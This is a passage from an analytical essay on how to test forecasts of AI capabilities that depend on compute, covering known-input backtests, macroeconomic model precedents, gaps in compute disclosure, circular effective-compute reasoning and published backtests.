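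A noisy forecast of compute can still be useful if the forecaster first moves it toward the average. Suppose an input forecast equals the true value plus independent noise, and the noise has the same variance as the input. Putting this forecast straight into the model gives no improvement over ignoring the input. Moving it halfway to the average first would halve the input's contribution to the mean squared error.

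Both sides of Ashley's inequality also have to be estimated from limited data, so a forecast might fail to satisfy it by chance. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) developed three formal tests of the inequality and applied them to six macroeconomic forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

The meaning of "variance" needs care for a growing quantity such as compute. Comparing a forecast's mean squared error with the variance across years is a meaningless test, because nobody would predict that next year's compute will equal the average of the past decade. If compute rises by half an order of magnitude a year for ten years, the variance of its logarithm across those years is about 2.1. A compute forecast that typically missed by a factor of 20 would pass the test, because its mean squared error would be about 1.7.

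The realistic alternative to a compute model is to extend the trend of capability over time. Let compute be X = c + gt + w, where t is the date, g is the growth rate and w is the deviation from trend. Then

Y = (a + bc) + bgt + bw + e

If the trend is right, a forecaster who extrapolates Y from the date alone is off by bw + e, where w is compute's deviation from its extrapolated trend. The variance in the criterion must therefore be Var(w), measured over the same lead time as the forecast. This variance usually grows with lead time. In the running example, the compute forecast is typically off by a factor of two, so it improves the capability forecast only if compute typically deviates from its trend by more than a factor of two.

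Many projections of compute are themselves extrapolated trends. When they are, MSE(X̂) equals Var(w), and a compute-based forecast is no more accurate than one that extrapolates capability over time. The compute model may still help a government answer conditional questions, such as what a chip shortage would do. It would improve unconditional forecasts only if it used information about compute that the trend doesn't contain, such as data centres under construction.

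A known-input test can't detect a useless input. It also favours models with many inputs, because every input enters at its correct value. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) warned of this for models of the economy in *Introduction and Summary*. Suppose a researcher adds a second input to the example, perhaps a measure of algorithmic progress. This reduces the standard deviation of the model error from 0.2 to 0.15, but errors in forecasting the new input add 0.03 to the ex ante mean squared error. The interval in the known-input test narrows from a factor of 2.1 to 1.8, while the interval for a real forecast widens from a factor of 3.9 to 4.2.

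### The Wharton and OBE models

Haitovsky and his co-authors also made an unusually thorough comparison of ex ante and ex post errors. They studied forecasts dating from 1966 to 1969 from two quarterly models of the American economy, one built by the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania and the other by the Office of Business Economics (OBE) in the US Department of Commerce. Each model had around fifty equations describing variables such as consumption and investment.

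The forecasters had to guess exogenous inputs, which are quantities the model doesn't determine, such as government spending. They also adjusted the equations by hand. If they expected a dock strike, for instance, they could lower the constant in the import equation and raise it again for the recovery. The researchers obtained the guesses and adjustments behind each forecast, so they could rerun the models with one or both replaced.

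*The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* (1974) divides a forecast's error into five parts. The first comes from the equation for the quantity itself. The second comes from the rest of the system, including the first error as it feeds through other equations. The third arises because the forecaster's adjustments don't fully correct the equations. The fourth comes from wrong guesses about exogenous inputs, and the fifth comes from earlier quarters' errors in forecasts that cover several quarters. The parts add up exactly to the total error only if the model is linear, though the paper reports that the nonlinear effects were small.

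The results for gross national product (GNP) were surprising. The figures below are average absolute errors for forecasts one year ahead, in billions of dollars, from Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*. GNP was about $850 billion in mid-1968.

| Adjustments to the equations | Wharton, inputs guessed | Wharton, inputs known | OBE, inputs guessed | OBE, inputs known |
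|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own | 6.6 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Mechanical rule | 14.3 | 13.8 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| None | 27.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 19.4 |

The mechanical rules shifted each equation according to its most recent errors. Knowing the inputs reduced the error in nominal GNP in only two of the six comparisons, both for Wharton. It never reduced the error in inflation-adjusted GNP, which grew in five comparisons and stayed the same in one. With the forecasters' own adjustments, using the true inputs raised the one-quarter-ahead error in nominal GNP from 3.8 to 6.0 for Wharton and from 2.1 to 4.4 for OBE.

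The adjustments made a much bigger difference than knowing the inputs. With known inputs, the adjustments reduced Wharton's year-ahead error from 23.8 to 8.7 and OBE's from 19.4 to 12.1. Knowing the inputs changed no error in the table by more than 4.0, partly because the forecasters' guesses of them weren't bad. Year-ahead guesses of government spending missed by only about $2.3 billion at Wharton and $2.4 billion at OBE.

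Wharton's real forecasts look slightly better than they were because the study replaced some of them. Wharton had assumed that an income tax surcharge would start earlier than it did, and that a strike at General Motors, which never happened, would reduce production in early 1968. For the affected quarters, Haitovsky and colleagues used alternative forecasts without these assumptions. They estimated that this made the average year-ahead error $1.2 billion too low. The substitution is odd in a study of wrong inputs because it removes two of the worst ones. Adding the $1.2 billion back gives an error of $7.8 billion, which is still below the $8.7 billion with known inputs.

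### Why known inputs can make a forecast look worse

In the formula for ex ante error, the covariance must have been negative and large enough to outweigh the error from the inputs. If the misses in X have standard deviation s, the model error has standard deviation σ, and their correlation is ρ, then for a positive b the known input makes the forecast look worse when

ρ < −bs / 2σ

In the compute example, the reversal requires a correlation below −0.75, which would be unusually strong. If the errors in compute forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.1, a correlation below −0.25 would be enough. So the reversal is most likely where forecasters already predict the inputs well.

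Wharton's GNP forecast for the third quarter of 1966 shows that guessing the inputs can either increase or reduce a forecast's error. With the true inputs and no adjustments by the forecasters, the model's forecast was about $12.5 billion too low, leaving aside errors in prices. Direct errors in the equations accounted for $7.2 billion of the shortfall and their effects on the rest of the system for another $7.0 billion, partly offset by an unexplained $1.7 billion. Using the guessed inputs lowered the forecast by a further $3.4 billion, making it worse. With the forecasters' adjustments, the forecast based on the true inputs was too high. The guessed inputs lowered that forecast by $3.3 billion, which brought it closer to the actual figure.

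Haitovsky and colleagues suspected that this was more than luck. By the time the forecasters finished, the first quarter of the forecast was half over, and they had early figures for it. If unemployment was 6% in those figures and the model gave 7%, they could adjust the unemployment equation until the answer was close to 6%. But if the model gave 7% only because of a wrong guess about government spending, the adjustment would compensate for that guess, and putting in the true spending later would move the forecast away from 6% again.

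This can't explain why the true inputs also failed to clearly improve forecasts made without any adjustments. The researchers suggested that the forecasters had also chosen some input guesses based on the GNP forecast that resulted. In their chapter on the OBE model, they concluded that wrong input guesses added no significant net error to its forecasts. They acknowledged that chance could explain the pattern in such a small sample. The period they studied also contained no recession, so it had few of the large surprises in policy or spending that would have made the inputs matter more.

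AI forecasters could easily do something similar. If a response curve that is too steep gives an implausibly early date for human-level AI, a forecaster might lower the assumed growth in compute instead of correcting the curve. The two errors could offset each other and leave the date about right. Using the realised compute would then make the forecast look worse and reveal the faulty curve.

Known inputs therefore don't always make a forecasting method look better, but the exception doesn't help anyone who needs conditional forecasts. If a model is accurate only when its inputs are wrong, it will give a bad forecast to an official who enters a real tax plan or chip restriction. For this reason, Haitovsky and colleagues took ex post accuracy as the true test of a model, and they found it difficult to recommend that policy makers rely on these models' conditional forecasts.

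### Known inputs as an upper bound on accuracy

Researchers can measure ex ante accuracy on past data by forecasting the inputs as well. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, did this for a model of the US economy with 106 exogenous variables. They predicted each variable from its own past values and a time trend, and re-estimated the model 40 times so that every forecast used only earlier data. They also used a version of the model that already existed in 1976, before the first forecast in the test.

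These forecasts were "quasi ex ante", because nobody had issued them at the time. Even with inputs crudely predicted from their past values, the model's forecasts of inflation-adjusted GNP a year ahead contained information missing from two leading commercial forecasts. Predicting the inputs this way makes the test much fairer than looking them up. It could even make the test too harsh, since a real forecaster would know about an announced tax cut that isn't reflected in past values. A test of AI forecasts that predicted compute only from past compute would likewise ignore announced data centres.

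A test with known inputs is still useful if researchers present it as an upper bound on accuracy. The best possible forecast given more information is at least as accurate, on average, as the best one given less. So if a model makes full use of the true input, better forecasts of that input can't raise the model's expected accuracy above its ex post accuracy.

*Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (Johnson, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that predicts 78 items in a company's accounts, such as costs and debts, up to 20 quarters ahead. Analysts often start from an assumption about future revenue and fill in the other items to match. The researchers gave Forma each company's true revenue for all 20 quarters and had it predict the rest. They described the result as an upper bound on how much a revenue assumption could help.

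Knowing true revenue reduced the average absolute error by about 6%, from 0.409 to 0.383 in standardised units. The share of the variation in changes that the forecasts explained rose from 30.5% to 34.8%. This gain was only 0.9 percentage points one quarter ahead but 7.4 points at 20 quarters, which fits the general pattern that inputs matter more in longer-range forecasts. The gain was 8.9 points for balance-sheet items but only 0.7 for cash-flow items, so an analyst who wants to predict cash flows has little reason to spend much time on revenue.

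The bound is generous. When Forma predicted a company's costs in the fourth quarter, it could see revenue through the twentieth, and later revenue may reflect events that also affected costs. An analyst's assumptions could not reliably include that information. Johnson and colleagues point out that the test also covers only companies that were still reporting in the quarter being predicted. However, they trained Forma on examples that included some true future values, so it had learned how to use them. Known inputs gave no ceiling on accuracy for the macroeconomic models of the 1960s, whose equations no longer fit the data.

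Someone with a record of past input forecasts can check whether the ceiling holds by testing whether the model's ex post errors are correlated with the errors in those input forecasts. A clearly negative correlation would be a sign that the two sets of errors are cancelling out.

Where the ceiling does hold, the gap below it helps a forecaster decide what to improve first. In the compute example, even a perfect compute forecast would leave the 90% interval at a factor of 2.1. Halving the typical miss in the compute forecast would narrow the interval from 3.9 to 2.6, while halving the model error would narrow it only to 3.3, so the forecaster should work on the compute forecast first.

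## Whether the assumed input can be measured afterwards

Anyone checking the Wharton forecasts could look up what the American government had actually spent. There are no comparable public accounts for compute. To check a forecast of what will follow "if the largest training run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP", someone has to know how large the run was, and often nobody outside the company does.

### Missing compute figures

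Fabricio Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but couldn't link the records of compute to the records of capability. He published an audit of the problem instead, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. It covers 62 systems, with a cutoff of 12 August 2026. Of these, 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, and the other 27 have parameters that their developers keep private. Costa took compute estimates mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, and time horizons from METR.

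| Public data | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and METR time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| METR time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems have both numbers, and those seven come from a narrow period.

The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the systems himself, partly for their usefulness in his planned compute analysis. He lists four earlier systems that he left out and warns that his percentages describe only this sample. But choosing systems for their compute records would make disclosure look better than it is, so the disclosure gap among closed systems is probably real, although developers know their own figures.

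Costa argues against treating the missing values as random. Whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the model's age, and whether the model is open. The gaps are therefore concentrated among recent closed models, which include most of the systems that capability forecasts cover.

Training runs without public compute estimates can make a condition look unmet when it was met. Suppose a forecast depends on some run passing 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2027, and the largest run with a public estimate reached 5 × 10²⁶. If companies are most secretive about their largest runs, the public record will often be wrong about whether such a condition was met. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts the number of large models up to 2028, lists selection effects in its database among its limitations. Its median forecast is 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a 90% interval of 45 to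 148. It also forecasts between 6 and 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Checking the second forecast requires knowing the compute of the largest run, so a single missing figure could change the whole count.

Missing figures can also distort the response curve. If some companies get more capability from each FLOP and keep their methods secret for that reason, a curve fitted to the disclosed models will overstate how much compute the others needed. Researchers can partly avoid this by testing open models themselves. Whitfill and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred horizons for Qwen 2.5 from other benchmarks. They can use these results to estimate the curve's slope, but not to determine how much compute went into a closed model.

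When developers don't report their inputs, outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the organisation does this for its database of models. Outsiders have little information about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Nvidia's chief executive put the number of chips at about 100,000 or more, and that OpenAI's president called the training run the company's first on more than 100,000.

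Calculating a training run's FLOP from its chip count also requires the chips' speed and the length of the run. If each of 100,000 chips performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would pass 10²⁷ FLOP after 116 days. It would reach about 5 × 10²⁶ in 60 days and about 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 150 days. If such estimates are typically off by a factor of two, even an estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ would leave roughly a one-in-three chance that the true figure was below 10²⁷.

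Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could feasibly track the inputs to AI capabilities, especially if developers have to report them honestly. A reporting requirement would help the officials who receive the reports, but it would help others only if the figures became public.

### What counts as training compute

Even if developers agreed to full disclosure, it would still be unclear what they should disclose. They train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeded.

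Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), so total training compute was almost the same as pre-training compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these techniques can match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

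GPT-5 was the first main GPT model to break the pattern of growing compute. Each earlier version was about 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that continuing that trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and applying new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and experiments. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

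Suppose someone in 2023 had forecast GPT-5's abilities "given 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute". OpenAI didn't use that amount, so GPT-5 doesn't test the forecast. But if the forecaster had published a curve of predicted ability against compute, a reader could look up the prediction for the amount OpenAI did use. Because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, any curve that rises with compute would rank GPT-5 lower, whereas GPT-5 performs better on the tasks being forecast.

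The forecaster could reply that the meaning of the condition had changed, because the curve described models with a standard, small amount of post-training and GPT-5 wasn't one of them. Some evidence supports this. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as the trend implied. So the old relation between pre-training and performance may have held while developers found gains elsewhere.

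Forecasters can excuse a miss by saying the training recipe changed only if they specified the recipe beforehand. GPT-5 doesn't test a forecast that assumed "pre-training compute, with post-training at about 1% of it". But a forecast that assumed "training compute", meaning all of it, was wrong, because capability forecasts have to allow for new training methods. If the forecaster never said which they meant, readers can't settle it afterwards, and the forecaster will be tempted to choose the more flattering reading.

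The definition of compute can determine whether it appears to have risen or fallen. In Epoch AI's illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve about the same as $20 million and $2 million with the new techniques, which cuts the cost of the final run by a factor of nine. Yet OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably larger than for GPT-4.5. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

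Whitfill and colleagues predict that a one-month time horizon at 50% success will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute follows the company's own projection. Their input is total research compute, including experiments, which they infer from spending figures and guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. Comparing the projection with the FLOP of OpenAI's largest training run would therefore not test whether the forecast's condition was met.

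Developers also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting the teacher's compute as well would make the figure for DistilBERT more than 30 times higher. A FLOP figure also might or might not include alignment, meaning work to make a model behave as its developers intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists alignment beside pre-training and reinforcement learning as one of the investments behind the model.

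A model's results now depend partly on how much computation it does while answering. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 43 on its index at the lowest effort setting and 57 at the highest. Training compute is the same at both settings, so a forecast that predicts the score from training compute also has to specify the effort setting.

### Effective compute and circular tests

A forecaster could count the gains from reinforcement learning as algorithmic progress. GPT-5 might then have more effective compute than GPT-4.5 despite using less training compute, and the response curve would still hold. But nobody observes the algorithmic multiplier directly. Researchers usually infer it from capability, and if they infer it from the same results that the forecast is about, no result could count against the forecast.

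Let h be the time horizon, C training compute and A the algorithmic multiplier, and suppose the forecast is

log h = constant + β (log C + log A)

After the event, h and C are known. The researcher solves for A:

log A = (log h − constant) / β − log C

Putting this A back into the first equation returns exactly the h that went in, whatever its value.

If β = 0.5, 100 times the effective compute gives ten times the time horizon. The forecaster expects training compute and the algorithmic multiplier each to grow tenfold, so they predict a horizon ten times as long. Training compute does grow tenfold. The table shows three possible outcomes for the horizon.

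| Actual growth in time horizon | Implied growth in effective compute | Implied growth in A | "Forecast" using realised effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 16× | 1.6× | 4× |
| 10× | 100× | 10× | 10× |
| 30× | 900× | 90× | 30× |

The last column always matches the first. But if someone had measured A independently and found that it grew threefold, effective compute would have grown 30 times and the curve would give a horizon 5.5 times as long. If the horizon had actually grown 30 times, the forecast would clearly have been wrong.

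Whitfill and colleagues apply this calculation to growth rates to estimate algorithmic progress. They divide the growth rate of the time horizon by a slope of about 0.45, subtract the growth rate of training compute, and get an improvement of about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. This is a legitimate way to estimate past progress, and it becomes circular only if someone uses the result to check whether effective compute predicted those same horizons.

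Recent estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much that a forecaster could also choose one to suit the outcome. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al.) combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with training compute when the methods stay the same, and attributes the rest of the improvement in leading models to algorithms. The central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range across the three families is 1 to 50. Llama 3.1 alone implies about 20, and the researchers say they don't know why it is so much higher than the other two.

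Aaron Scher's estimate is higher still. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach a given score and estimates how fast that minimum falls. The median across score levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own weights is about 60-fold. Results for individual score levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. He expects a 20-fold fall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

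| Source | Annual reduction in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× (95% interval) |
| Ho and co-authors | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× (80% interval) |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) |

Some of this spread comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure describes how little compute later developers need to match an existing capability, which distillation makes easier. It isn't meant for forecasts of the most capable models. Missing compute figures also affect the estimate, because Scher left out closed models without good compute estimates, such as OpenAI's o1. He concedes that o1 may have reached one score level before Grok 3 and with less compute, which would make his slope for that level too steep.

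The estimates also depend on the chosen level of performance, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains. Early models can reach a low level with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. For a high level, they might have needed an almost unlimited amount, which makes algorithms appear to explain nearly all of the improvement.

Over two years, growth of 3.5 times a year compounds to a factor of about 12, and growth of 20 times a year to a factor of 400. With β = 0.5, the resulting time-horizon forecasts differ by a factor of almost six. A forecaster who may pick the multiplier afterwards can therefore excuse a very large miss, even without deliberately reasoning in a circle.

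The simplest remedy is to forecast A as well. If a forecaster says in 2026 that algorithms will improve sixfold a year until 2028, and then keeps to that number, the horizon prediction can be proved wrong, although this tests the curve and the assumed multiplier only together.

Another remedy, estimating A from different benchmarks, helps less than it seems to because benchmark results tend to rise together. The capability score in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* correlates strongly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85). A multiplier inferred from that score would already contain much of the information in the horizon it was supposed to predict.

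Training experiments come closest to independent measurement. Researchers can train models with an old and a new method and compare how much compute each needs for the same result. Epoch AI describes such a comparison between LSTMs, an older type of language model, and Transformers, the type in use today. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so a single multiplier may not exist. The experiments were also far smaller than a leading training run, and applying their results at 10²³ FLOP requires extrapolating over several orders of magnitude.

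### Legal conditions

Laws are much easier to observe than compute. Under Executive Order 14110, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from developers of models above a compute threshold. President Biden issued the order in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and its text and both dates are public.

Yet people who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether the United States "regulated frontier AI" in 2024. The order required reporting but did not set up a licensing system. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four possible gaps in rules based on training compute: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to train another, expanding a smaller model, and using more compute when the model is run. A licensing law might apply only to new models, take effect years after it passes, or go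 largely unenforced.

People can agree on a compute threshold and still not know whether a training run passed it. The facts about a law are usually known, but people have to decide whether they meet the forecast's condition. Forecasters can settle most of that in advance by naming features of the law. For example, "A federal statute that bars training above 10²⁷ FLOP without a licence is in force on 1 January 2028" leaves far less room for argument than "the United States adopts licensing". Laws that meet only part of the description need a separate scoring rule.

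### Fixing the quantity, the source and the rule for revisions

A forecaster who uses compute as a condition has to specify, when making the forecast, whose compute counts, over what period, and whether it includes post-training, experiments, failed runs and teacher models. If the forecast uses effective compute, the forecaster also has to state the multiplier or a way of calculating it that doesn't use the results being predicted.

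The second is the source. Naming Epoch AI's database helps, but its definitions can change. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the organisation redefined its confidence labels in terms of 90% intervals. A forecast that counts only "confident" estimates could resolve differently before and after such a change, so the forecaster should save a copy of the definitions. The source also shouldn't use a model's test scores to estimate its undisclosed compute, because that would bring back the circularity.

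Some models will have no compute estimate. Cancelling their forecasts would mostly remove leading closed models, so it is better to agree on someone who will give a range and to calculate the forecast at both ends. If the range is 3 × 10²⁷ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the outcome contradicts the forecast at both ends, the evaluation hardly depends on the exact figure.

The source may also change its numbers later, which can change a forecast's score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* describes an early version of Scher's analysis that took every compute entry directly from Epoch AI's database. It gave an improvement of about 200 times a year, largely because the entries for a couple of models were wrong. His method uses the model with the lowest compute at each score, so one figure that is far too low can set the whole trend. A forecaster could score the forecast on the estimates available six months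 after the deadline, then publish a second score if later corrections change the result.

Scher's own prediction came close to meeting all three requirements, as it specified the quantity, the sources and the date. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on Artificial Analysis's index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and gave an 80% interval from a tenth of that to ten times as much. But Artificial Analysis now gives GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, a top score of 57, so the scale must have changed. Scher gave no rule for that case. To settle the prediction as he meant it, someone would have to run the 2025 version of the index on the models released since.

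## Backtests of AI forecasts with compute known and with dates alone

A backtest avoids a wait like the year that Scher's prediction took, but the researcher running it can use facts that a forecaster would not have had. In backtests of AI forecasts, these are mainly:

- how much compute the test models used
- how the test models scored on other benchmarks
- which models developers released, and when

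Nobody forecasting in 2023 could have listed the models of 2024. A backtest covers only models that were trained successfully, that their developers chose to release, and that somebody evaluated, so it leaves out the failures and delays that a real forecaster has to allow for.

David Owen of Epoch AI published an early backtest of forecasts based on compute in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used benchmark scores instead of compute in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Pimpale and co-authors (2025) compared compute with release dates as inputs, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a short test of a trend over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used compute again, with thousands of newer models, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model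 Capabilities*.

| Backtest | Uses test models' compute | Uses their other scores | Uses the list of released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ruan and colleagues, main method | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pimpale and co-authors, from compute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pimpale and co-authors, from dates | No | No | Yes |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

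The rows for Pimpale and co-authors describe their tests of complete forecasts, from compute or date to benchmark score.

### Early tests with compute or benchmark scores supplied

Owen fitted S-shaped curves relating training compute to benchmark scores for eleven kinds of language model spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He then predicted the scores of models with about ten times as much compute as those in the fit. His predictions missed by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks. Average scores are easier to predict because the errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

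Owen used the larger models' actual compute, so the 6-point error doesn't include the error from predicting compute. If leading developers quadruple their compute every year, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and an error of 6 points would be very good for a forecast that had to predict compute that far ahead.

Owen also put models from different families on one curve. Ruan and colleagues argue that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and they used two relations to allow for this:

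S = θ log C + ν

σ⁻¹(Y) = β · S + α

Here C is training compute, Y is accuracy on the task of interest, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function. S is a short list of general capability scores the researchers calculated from common benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Three scores captured about 97% of the variation among 77 models from 21 families. For a given task, β and α are the same for every model, but each family has its own θ and ν.

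This is why the method needs benchmark results from a new family first. Suppose a developer announces a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on unusually good data. Nobody knows the family's θ and ν yet, so the compute figure doesn't determine S. Once someone runs the model on the common benchmarks, S can be calculated from its scores. The model might turn out to be as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be, and the second relation then gives its likely accuracy on harder tasks. The method can therefore save the cost of running a difficult test, but it can't predict how good next year's models will be. A forecaster could estimate θ and ν from a family's smaller members and extrapolate to a larger one, but would then have to assume the larger model's compute.

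Ruan and colleagues tested four tasks on which earlier work had reported sudden jumps in ability. They usually fitted their curves on 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. They used a lower cut-off for the two arithmetic tasks. Predictions from S were accurate, while predictions from compute had much larger squared errors. The comparison favoured S, because S contains the test models' own results.

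The split was also by compute rather than date. Phi-2, a small model from December 2023, was in the group used for fitting, while the largest Llama 2 model, from July 2023, was in the test group. So the curves could reflect training methods that appeared after some of the models they were used to predict.

The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 to guard against hindsight in their choice of method, then checked them that September on 20 newer models. One was Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 450 times the usual cut-off. The curves still worked well, but the researchers needed the new models' benchmark scores before they could make a prediction.

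They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent by fitting a curve to weaker models. The prediction was accurate, but it used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks. It also provides very little evidence about agents in general, because GPT-4 was the only test model on one of the two agent benchmarks and one of two on the other.

### Compute against release dates

Pimpale and co-authors tested whether a model's compute predicts its scores better than its release date does. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. In each of three tests, they fitted the forecasting methods on earlier models and predicted the scores of a later group. They then added that group to the data for the next fit.

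Their six methods start from either compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either a model's Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between the answers of two chatbots, or the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models.

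| Prediction | Error using compute | Error using release date |
|---|---|---|
| All models, directly | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Frontier models, directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Frontier models, through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Frontier models, through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

A perfect score is 1, so an error of 0.102 is about 10 percentage points. Compute predicts scores clearly better than release date does across all models, because developers release small and large models at the same time. Meta released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same day, and a method that uses only the date has to predict the same score for all three.

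Frontier models, the most capable at the time of their release, vary much less in size, and compute loses most of its advantage in predicting their performance. The date predicts better through both intermediate measures, even though the compute-based methods used the models' actual compute.

The small advantage of using compute rather than dates alone in the direct test of frontier models would probably disappear in a real forecast, because compute would also have to be predicted. If the figures are root mean square errors and the errors are independent, an extra error of 0.038 from predicting compute would cancel the advantage. If ten times the compute raises a score by 20 points, mispredicting compute by a factor of 1.6, which is a typical miss, would add enough error to do this.

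However, few of the 38 models are frontier models, and the three tests share them. With five independent errors for each method, two equally good methods would show a gap at least as large as the one between 0.082 and 0.105 more than half the time. A gap as large as the one for Elo would arise by chance about one time in seven. The results are a good reason to doubt that known compute gives a large advantage at the frontier, but they don't establish that dates are better.

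### Why a date can beat known compute

A model's release date reflects algorithmic progress as well as compute. Suppose that each year the best models have used four times as much compute and their algorithms have become eight times as efficient. Their effective compute has then grown 32-fold a year. A curve of performance against compute, fitted to these models, attributes the whole 32-fold gain to the fourfold increase in compute.

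Now suppose next year's best model uses no more compute than this year's, but better algorithms raise its effective compute 8-fold. The compute curve predicts no growth, which is too low by a factor of 8. The trend over time predicts 32-fold growth, which is too high by a factor of 4, so it is more accurate than the compute curve even though the compute figure is exactly right.

If algorithms had only doubled in efficiency each year, the forecast from compute would have been more accurate. Effective compute would double, so the compute curve would be off by a factor of 2. The trend over time would predict 8-fold growth and again be off by a factor of 4. In this model, when a frontier system's compute departs from its trend, the forecast from the date alone is more accurate if algorithms have contributed more than compute to past progress.

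The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggest that compute growth and algorithmic progress contributed similar amounts to capability gains. Leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the paper's capability scale. With constant compute, algorithmic progress would have added about 0.3 units a year, though this figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

Fitting the curve to models of many sizes released together separates the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because those models differ mostly in compute. A prediction for next year still has an error, because it leaves out a year of algorithmic progress.

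Going through Elo raised the error of forecasts based on compute from 0.119 to 0.197, while it reduced the error of forecasts based on dates from 0.125 to 0.095. Algorithmic progress may also explain why compute did worse through Elo. People's votes probably depend a lot on how a developer trains a model to converse, and that training used little compute in the period Pimpale and co-authors studied.

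### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and co-authors also made real forecasts, predicting Elo from release date and benchmark scores from Elo. This method needs no compute figures, which is useful because most closed models in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* lack one. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Each model worked as an agent with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. The researchers made one forecast for these simple agents and a higher one for the best agents anyone would have built by January 2026.

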